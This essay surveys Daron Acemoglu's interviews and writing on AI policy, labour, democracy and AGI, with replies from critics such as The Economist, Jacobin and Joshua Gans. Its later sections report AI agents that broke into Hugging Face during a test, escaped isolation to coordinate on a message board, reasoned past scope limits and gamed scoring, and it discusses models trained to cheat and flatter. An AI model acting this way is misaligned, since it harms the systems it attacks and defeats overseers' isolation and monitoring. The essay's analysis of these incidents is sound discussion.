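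Acemoglu told Edmonds that the United States was "the one who's behind in terms of regulation". He wouldn't bet on a landmark American law within five years, because technology companies lobby so heavily and, in his view, control the media. His "small degree of hope" came from the Progressive Era of the early 20th century, when reformers took on monopolies that controlled senators. He told Policy Prompt that his own influence on policy was "minuscule", and that European, British and Canadian policymakers were more interested in outside ideas than American ones.

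He didn't discuss the EU's AI Act with Carroll, Edmonds or the Policy Prompt hosts, although the EU had adopted it that spring. His proposals are mostly about jobs, data and market power, while the Act mainly sets safety and transparency requirements according to risk. He came closer to discussing such requirements in an October 2026 post, reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026). He wrote that the right regulation depends on whether the problem is superintelligence or "distorted intelligence", which he suspects AI companies are creating as they pursue impressive capabilities.

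### Why not automate everything and share the money?

Kempf raised the most obvious alternative. If machines can produce far more, why not let them, and then redistribute the gains?

Acemoglu called this argument "deceptively attractive" and said it had versions on both the right and the left. In the right's version, which he associated with the investor Peter Thiel and Silicon Valley, entrepreneurs create wonderful machines that eventually benefit everyone. For the left's version, he cited the title of a British book, *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, in which machines do the work and society shares the output. He thought both were flawed. When Kempf asked how he would imagine doing it now, he replied, "Give up that dream." He said sharing prosperity would always be a struggle, and workers would need countervailing powers and a different kind of technology to win it.

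Acemoglu didn't spell out what was wrong with the idea, but he gave Carroll part of an argument. Carroll had asked who would buy the products of a fully automated factory if ordinary people had no income. Acemoglu replied that the economy could turn to serving the rich, with expensive personal trainers and more sommeliers. So the owners of the machines wouldn't have to share their wealth to have customers. If they didn't need workers either, a strike would no longer threaten them. Everyone else would depend on politics for a share, at a time when wealth and influence were unusually concentrated.

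Redistribution alone also can't replace everything a job provides. Acemoglu told Kempf that people enjoy the company and conversation that come with work, and that it would be dystopian to remove them for the sake of efficiency.

Still, he rejected two extreme positions without refuting the moderate one. The Silicon Valley version he described involves no redistribution, only trust that the benefits will spread. Many people would take the moderate position, accepting a good deal of automation and handling its effects through ordinary taxes, benefits and retraining, much as Sweden did. *Envisioning the Future of Work* (Spencer, 2026) contrasts Acemoglu and Johnson's approach with a "post-work" position that aims to overcome paid work, but people can support better benefits without sharing that aim.

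Acemoglu's own programme faces the same political problem as redistribution. A government strong enough to take 30% of Google's and Facebook's advertising revenue is probably strong enough to tax their profits and give people the money. Redistribution would still work if the attempt to redirect AI failed. If machines eventually do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, equal taxes on labour and machinery won't preserve wages, and benefits will be the main remaining way to support people's incomes.

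### Can anyone recognise worker-friendly AI in advance?

Acemoglu ended his list for Kempf by admitting that identifying worker-friendly technologies "is not always easy". This is probably the hardest problem for his plan to redirect AI, and interviewers hardly pursued it.

Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026) quotes a definition from Acemoglu's paper with Autor and Johnson: pro-worker technologies "make human skills and expertise more valuable" by expanding what workers can do. That definition depends on a technology's effects, but a government has to choose what to subsidise before it knows them. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act* lists features that someone could check earlier. The tool should be reliable and built for a particular field, help people develop their skills, and discourage them from trusting it blindly.

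A tool could have all these features and still lower wages. Suppose an AI assistant helps ordinary electricians work almost as well as the best ones. Electricians gain if customers want many more repairs, but otherwise fewer electricians are needed. And if the assistant cuts training to a few weeks, experienced electricians will face more competition from newcomers. The assistant for nurses has a similar problem, since it would help them partly by giving them doctors' work.

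Historical examples also suggest that choosing which inventions to subsidise is hard. Spinning machines were pure automation, yet by Acemoglu's own account they created the boom in weaving. An 18th-century official who subsidised only worker-friendly inventions might well have rejected them. Henry Ford created new jobs without aiming to. Acemoglu told Edmonds that Ford would have been "delighted" to run his factories without workers, but the technology of the time didn't allow it. The economics blogger Noah Smith made a related objection in his Noahpinion review of "Power and Progress", arguing that the book's examples don't show out-of-touch technologists inventing the wrong things.

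In newer work, Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott reported that American areas with lower birth rates later had faster wage growth, and argued that a shortage of young workers had encouraged labour-saving technology. In August 2026 Smith objected that Acemoglu couldn't reassure people that automation would raise wages in an ageing society while warning them that it pushes wages down.

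The two claims can both be true, because a robot that fills a vacancy doesn't put anyone out of work. Acemoglu relied on that distinction when he told Edmonds that China should automate. But the same robot could then be good for workers in Shanghai and bad for workers in Ohio, so nobody could tell just by examining a robot whether it was worker-friendly.

Some of his policies avoid the problem, because officials can equalise taxes or break up a monopoly without judging any particular tool. Demonstration projects also help. A government could try an AI assistant in 20 hospitals and see what happened to nurses' pay and hiring before spending more. Such projects are better than the general subsidies he suggested in 2023, although a trial in 20 hospitals can't show what would happen to wages once every hospital had the assistant.

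### Criticism from The Economist and the left

On 17 August 2026, as Acemoglu was publishing a new book, *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, The Economist ran an article that called him "oddly unconvincing". Il Post's *L'“Economist” contro l'economista più popolare al mondo* (2026) called the article exceptionally critical. In a passage that Smith reproduces, an unnamed economist accused Acemoglu of using his models "to inform populist policies that have been tried before and failed". Samanyolu Haber's *Daron Acemoğlu’ndan The Economist’e sert tepki* (2026) reported that the magazine also saw his influence in a statement by a group of economists and found the statement's approach to AI unclear.

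The quotation doesn't identify the policies that failed, and it is hard to apply to his main proposals. Austria, for example, taxes digital advertising, but at 5%, so its experience is little evidence of what a 30% tax would do.

Acemoglu said The Economist's critique of his work "feels like a hit piece", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*. The Economist published his reply on 21 August. He wrote that if this was the best it could do against 33 years of work, it was the criticism that was unconvincing, as Yıldız (2026) reported in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*. He restated his AI policies in Nature the same day, according to Dhaka Courier, which argued that attacking his reputation weakens the case for worker-centred AI.

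The socialist magazine Jacobin took Acemoglu's side against The Economist but shared one of its complaints. In Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), the Spanish economist and former minister Alberto Garzón presented The Economist's attack as a response to Acemoglu's support for the working class, but a caption called Acemoglu's proposals "all too vague". Gerard Di Trolio was more specific in Jacobin's *The Call for Working-Class Liberalism Is Coming From Inside the House* (2026), writing that Acemoglu's case needed a fuller account of class, war and worker organisation.

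The tax proposals are specific enough for a finance ministry to start drafting, so it is unfair to call them "vague". The criticism is fairer for the subsidies, and Di Trolio is right about worker organisation. Acemoglu told Kempf that old-style unions would no longer work and told Edmonds that a better future depended on collective bargaining. His four policies of July 2026 include neither a new kind of union nor a way to strengthen the existing ones.

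## What did he say AI cannot do, and which dangers did he take seriously?

Acemoglu wants engineers to build tools for people partly because he believes people can do things that machines can't. When Justin Kempf asked him what those things were, on Democracy Paradox in May 2023, he warned that this was "a contentious area", then talked about creativity and social intelligence. A tailor or a carpenter invents new designs while solving practical problems, and he thought automation would lose that. People also feel empathy, argue with each other and make decisions in groups.

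He didn't think bigger machines would necessarily close the gap. He said Alan Turing and the logician Alonzo Church had treated the mind as a computer before computers existed. If they were right, a big enough machine could do whatever a brain does, including create. Acemoglu thought this missed what was unique about people. But he also said "we don't understand how humans think", and he offered little evidence for his side. He mentioned Noam Chomsky's argument that children learn language in a fundamentally different way from machines, and in some ways a better one. But a machine can get the same result by a different method. A calculator, one of his own examples of a useful machine, doesn't do arithmetic the way a schoolchild does.

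He also distinguished between kinds of AI, and this has held up better. Most AI in 2023 found patterns in huge amounts of other people's data. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go using data it generated by playing against itself. Acemoglu said that approach worked only where the rules were very clear, as in a parlour game, and that police couldn't use it to predict crime because their opponents are people.

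### "Humans are underrated"

By 2024 he was making narrower claims. He told Sean Carroll on Mindscape that social interaction, creativity, wisdom and judgment were all beyond language models "right now", and that the models couldn't do anything in the physical world. He was describing the software of 2024, so later software could prove him out of date. In 2023 he had been talking about what minds are, which no experiment was likely to settle soon.

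He was blunter that June, when Greg Rosalsky of NPR's Planet Money asked him why there were still so many jobs for translators. In Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024), a reprint of NPR's article, he said there was "pretty much nothing that humans do as meaningful occupation" that generative AI could now do, and that at best it could help. He called translation one of the best test cases, because if AI could take over any occupation it would be that one, but he found AI unreliable even there.

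Employment seemed to support him, since the number of interpreters and translators in the United States grew 11% between 2020 and 2023, according to census data that Rosalsky cited. But a job can survive because AI makes the service cheaper and customers buy more of it, which is how the head of the language app Duolingo explained the demand. Acemoglu expected most translators' incomes to fall as AI let more people do the work, a forecast that assumes AI can do a good deal of translating. He made exceptions for people like literary translators and diplomatic interpreters.

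Rosalsky interviewed him again for an episode of The Indicator, which MIT's *Is AI overrated?* (2024) dates to 25 July. Asked whether generative AI would bring revolutionary changes to the economy within a decade, Acemoglu said, "No. No. Definitely not," unless you counted companies investing too much and regretting it. He thought AI was overrated mainly because people in the industry didn't see how versatile human skills are, so they underrated humans and ranked machines too high. He had made the same point to Kempf with the story of Elon Musk, who automated Tesla's factory so heavily that it couldn't produce the cars he had promised, then admitted that humans were underrated.

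Some of the harshest lines from that episode came from Rosalsky, not Acemoglu. Rosalsky and his co-host had flipped a coin for sides, and he had to argue that AI was overrated. In the written version, Michigan Public's *10 reasons why AI may be overrated* (2024), Rosalsky wrote that these systems had no judgment or reasoning. *AI Isn’t ‘Revolutionary Change,’ and Its Benefits Are ‘Exaggerated,’ Says MIT Economist* (Shibu, 2024) changed NPR's figure from 5% of tasks to 5% of jobs.

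### Mathematics and the claim about creativity

The claim about creativity has held up worst. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025.

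djbinder checked the top 300 problems and found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, against a quarter of human results over the past decade. This suggests that the machines weren't just finding counterexamples by searching faster than people can. We would call these proofs creative if a person had produced them, and it's hard to see why the word shouldn't apply here.

Acemoglu's remark about AlphaZero suggests why AI made early progress in mathematics. The rules are clear and a computer can check a finished proof, so a model can practise with reliable feedback. No program can check whether a jacket is beautiful. AI may be creative in tailoring too, but its success with theorems isn't evidence that it is.

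The mathematical results are also little evidence about physical work, since a model that can settle a famous conjecture still can't rewire a kitchen. Acemoglu told NPR that within ten years generative AI would still be unable to do most tasks outside an office, which covers construction, restaurants and much of manufacturing. (He had little doubt that self-driving cars were coming, but didn't know when.) The mathematical results don't contradict his claim about social interaction either.

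In June 2026 he told Fortune that AI was still not great at hard tasks. He wanted a tool that could pick out the best research in a field, ignore the worst and let the user question it. In the same interview, which MEXC reposted, he argued that current models can't read a room or make non-obvious connections between fields. The second claim was badly timed, because the run of mathematical results was just beginning, and solving an old problem usually requires a connection that others missed. By August he was praising AI's progress in mathematics.

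He still doubted that AGI was close, partly because he doubted AI's reliability in complicated professional work. Producing a proof that a computer can check is weak evidence of that reliability, because flaws in a lawyer's advice, for example, may take years to show.

### Geniuses, machines and democracy

Acemoglu worried about the power of AI companies well before he conceded much about what their products could do. He told Kempf that one model of AI was "fundamentally anti-democratic". In this model, geniuses design machines, the machines collect everyone's data, and algorithms make better decisions for people than people would make for themselves.

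His example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI first trained to predict the next word in text from encyclopedias, books, newspapers and Reddit, which he regarded as free labour. Some of that text is racist or deranged, and the model would repeat it, so the company trained it again to avoid certain statements. "But who decides what is allowed and what is not allowed?" he asked. He said Germans had agreed through their democracy to keep Nazi propaganda off the air, whereas a few engineers at one company decided what ChatGPT could say.

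This is a fair complaint about accountability, but it doesn't yet show that democracy suffers. Newspaper editors also decide what not to print, and nobody votes on it. Democracies live with this because readers can buy another paper and the law limits every editor. Legislatures can pass laws for chatbots too. Centralised design could weaken democracy only if a great many people relied on a few similar models and couldn't easily notice what the designers had left out.

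Kempf said that carpenters, lawyers and office workers bring different experiences to a public debate, while AI models trained on the same data would offer only one perspective. Acemoglu agreed, and added that giving a model more diverse material wouldn't be enough. He said people also need civil society and democratic institutions to make their differences productive.

Two of his own examples complicate his argument. He admires Taiwan's use of AI in democratic platforms, but experts had to design those too. He also told Kempf that about 25 years earlier he had expected the internet to help democracy. By his account it turned out badly, even though the early internet was much less centralised than ChatGPT. Who owns a technology and how they make money from it may matter more than how centralised its original design was.

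The economist Tyler Cowen raised another difficulty, models that anyone can download, in the July 2026 Conversations with Tyler episode *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone with enough hardware can retrain such a model to follow different rules, which makes it harder for a few American companies to control what AI may say. But most people will never retrain a model, and the leading downloadable one is Chinese, so its makers answer to a government that censors political speech.

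Acemoglu thinks the industry's power rests on more than control over data and models. He told Carroll that this power had "nothing to do with tanks and guns" and came from the ability to inspire and persuade. If union leaders were on television every day instead of technology executives, he said, people would think differently about workers. When Carroll asked about the 20-page software agreements that everyone accepts without reading, Acemoglu took them as a sign that people had been persuaded they didn't matter as individuals.

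He returned to the subject of democracy in October 2026, in a series of questions about AI on X. He wrote that companies keep announcing that AI will transform every part of life while arguing that experts should be left to manage it. He found these two claims hard to reconcile in a democracy. He listed the arguments for leaving AI to experts, including that voters are too polarised, that most don't understand AI well enough, and that competition will restrain the companies. He replied to the first that polarisation can be overcome and that big decisions sometimes bring a society together.

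That is optimistic, given how little he expected from Congress in 2024. But voters can decide whether they want AI in schools without understanding how a model works, just as they can vote on nuclear power without understanding a reactor. Most of the people who write the technical rules will still be experts.

### Outrage, and the race for AGI

The danger he described most concretely was that social media companies keep people online by provoking them, which was his reason for proposing an advertising tax. He told Carroll that Wikipedia had a different business model and so didn't do this. Carroll objected that he would start reading about mitochondria there and two hours later be reading about the Dead Sea Scrolls. Acemoglu conceded that Carroll was an exception.

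Acemoglu's worry about AGI is partly about what companies neglect while they chase it. If powerful companies think the most exciting goal is to rush towards AGI, he told Carroll, "that's what we're gonna get", even if it creates safety problems and inequality on the way. He thinks markets are good at allocating apples and oranges but bad at choosing between whole paradigms of technology. His doubt that AGI is near is consistent with his objection to the race, because the money and engineers are going into it whether or not AGI is near.

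He also fears what would happen if the companies succeeded. In July 2026 he called the focus on AGI "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). A month earlier he had asked Fortune what would happen to democracy if 30% or 40% of new graduates couldn't find jobs. He suggested that big companies should hope he was right that AI wouldn't be so useful.

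A newer worry is that AI could erode shared knowledge. *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop* describes Acemoglu's model, in which people earn private rewards from information that fits their own situation, while everyone benefits from a shared stock of general knowledge. AI agents make the situation-specific information more valuable and weaken the incentive to produce general knowledge. Suppose a programmer who used to post questions on a public forum now asks an AI agent in private. The programmer gets a faster answer, but nobody else can read it, and the next AI model has less to learn from. Acemoglu's model describes a possible outcome, which would be less worrying if AI could produce new general knowledge itself, as it has begun to do in mathematics.

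### What he signed

Neither Kempf nor Carroll asked Acemoglu whether AI might kill everyone or escape human control, but he had been in that argument before. In 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander attacked Acemoglu's Washington Post article in an Astral Codex Ten post, *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* Alexander accused him of reasoning that AI can't cause future problems because it causes present ones.

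Whatever he meant then, he has since put his name to warnings about the future:

- **March 2023.** He appears among the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technology. The signatories wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- **October 2025.** He signed the same institute's call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on 22 October.
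- **July 2026.** He joined more than 200 economists and AI researchers in a statement on the economy, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced.

The first two do not prove that he expects a catastrophe. The 2023 signatories asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization", but also about propaganda and automating away fulfilling jobs. They wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is close to what he told Kempf two months later.

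The 2025 statement would lift the ban only if there is broad scientific agreement that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (both conditions are given in full in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Someone who cares mainly about democracy could sign because of the second condition. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe. The institute campaigns on the issue, so its poll calls for some caution.

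The July 2026 statement seems at odds with Acemoglu's forecasts. Its organisers warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Only weeks earlier, Acemoglu had repeated his forecast of a very small gain in productivity. The two claims are compatible because the organisers said only that AI "could" have this effect, and Acemoglu's own comment for the announcement was about the "urgent need to redirect AI". John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, mocked the idea of redirecting AI. He wrote that he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and that the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Acemoglu draws a different lesson from nuclear physics. He told Carroll that the same discoveries could produce reactors or bombs, so somebody was always going to choose how to use them.

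### "Distorted intelligence"

The question of control became less hypothetical in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Acemoglu responded in September with an essay for Project Syndicate, *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), which Social Europe republished in October. He argues that the problem is that the models' makers have trained them badly, not that the models are too advanced.

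His explanation starts with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a score, and changes to score higher next time. The score is always an imperfect measure of what people want. A company may reward user approval, time spent, finished tasks or benchmark results. A model rewarded for approval learns to flatter, and one rewarded for finished tasks may learn to cheat. Acemoglu quoted the reasoning log of an agent in the Hugging Face attack, in which the agent wrote that the break-in was out of scope and then added, "task impossible, peers doing it." He compared this to social media, where companies also pursued growth and a few narrow numbers.

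The second part of his explanation is more speculative. Companies could use separate models for law, coding and mathematics, or at least separate applications that draw on only some of a model's abilities, but they keep adjusting one enormous model. Acemoglu suspects that each round of training overfits it to the latest test and distorts its behaviour elsewhere, though he said it was impossible to know for sure. The result would be "a brittle house of cards". In the Norwegian version, Agenda Magasin's *Vi har bygget en motor uten å sørge for at bilen kan* (2026), he writes that most people see the Hugging Face attack as the work of a supercar that has developed a will of its own and wants to take the wheel. He sees a car with a good engine whose steering and brakes don't work.

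He would use simpler metrics that are harder to game and limit models to clearly defined domains such as legal work. This applies the idea of machine usefulness to safety.

The evidence for the first part is good. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the attack and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The log also gives some support to what he told Carroll about judgment. The agent knew it was going too far and went ahead because others were doing it.

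The house of cards claim is harder to believe. If each new skill damaged the others, models should have got worse at something as they got better at mathematics and coding, but they have mostly improved at many things together. Training may make their conduct worse while their abilities grow, but in that case they aren't about to collapse, which makes them more dangerous.

METR's findings also weaken the comparison with a car, because the agents recruited each other, which faulty cars don't do. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate on a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Acemoglu wrote that he saw no compelling evidence that models would escape human control "if they are better trained and monitored". Many people who worry about losing control would agree, but they doubt that companies will meet that condition, and by his own account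 the companies haven't so far.

### Joshua Gans's reply

The economist Joshua Gans, a co-author of *Prediction Machines*, answered Acemoglu's questions on X one by one and collected the exchange on 10 October. Acemoglu had first asked whether the problem was superintelligence or distorted intelligence. He thought people were confusing intelligence with the pursuit of goals, which even plants and insects do. Real intelligence, he wrote, is general, holistic and usually well adapted to its surroundings. He used this definition to argue that machines fell short of intelligence, though in 2023 he had told Kempf that experts couldn't agree on a definition of artificial intelligence and that the emphasis on intelligence was itself a mistake.

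Gans thought the choice was false, because an AI can be both superintelligent and distorted. He pointed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that pursues the goal of making paperclips so successfully that it causes a disaster. AI safety researchers have worried about badly specified goals for years. Gans is right that making a system more capable doesn't fix a bad goal, which makes Acemoglu's diagnosis much less reassuring.

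Despite their argument, Acemoglu and Gans partly agreed about who sets AI's goals. Acemoglu had asked whose objectives AI should follow, since those of AI executives differ from those of American workers. Gans replied that a person always chooses what a machine-learning system aims for, so the people in AI laboratories are pushing their choices onto everyone else, sometimes without anyone noticing. He cited the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its models without a public convention. Acemoglu made nearly the same point about the engineers at OpenAI.

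Gans objected most to the remedy. Confining AI to safe domains, he wrote, would treat it like a dangerous pathogen and leave experimentation to a few people. It was the sort of top-down solution that Acemoglu criticises elsewhere. Under such a policy, the public might never have heard of AI, and start-ups would have had no chance. Gans admitted his bias, as he has a start-up of his own, an AI teaching assistant. His objection is strong against keeping general chatbots off the market, but weaker against limits on particular products. For example, a company could sell a legal assistant that reads contracts but can't run code on other people's computers, and customers would lose very little.

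Gans would rather deal with problems as they appear. He argued that people have learned to manage other people with all their distortions, so they can probably learn to manage AI. That argument works for a chatbot that flatters its users, because someone can notice and correct it. It is less reassuring for the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved about 700 OpenAI agents rather than one reckless employee.
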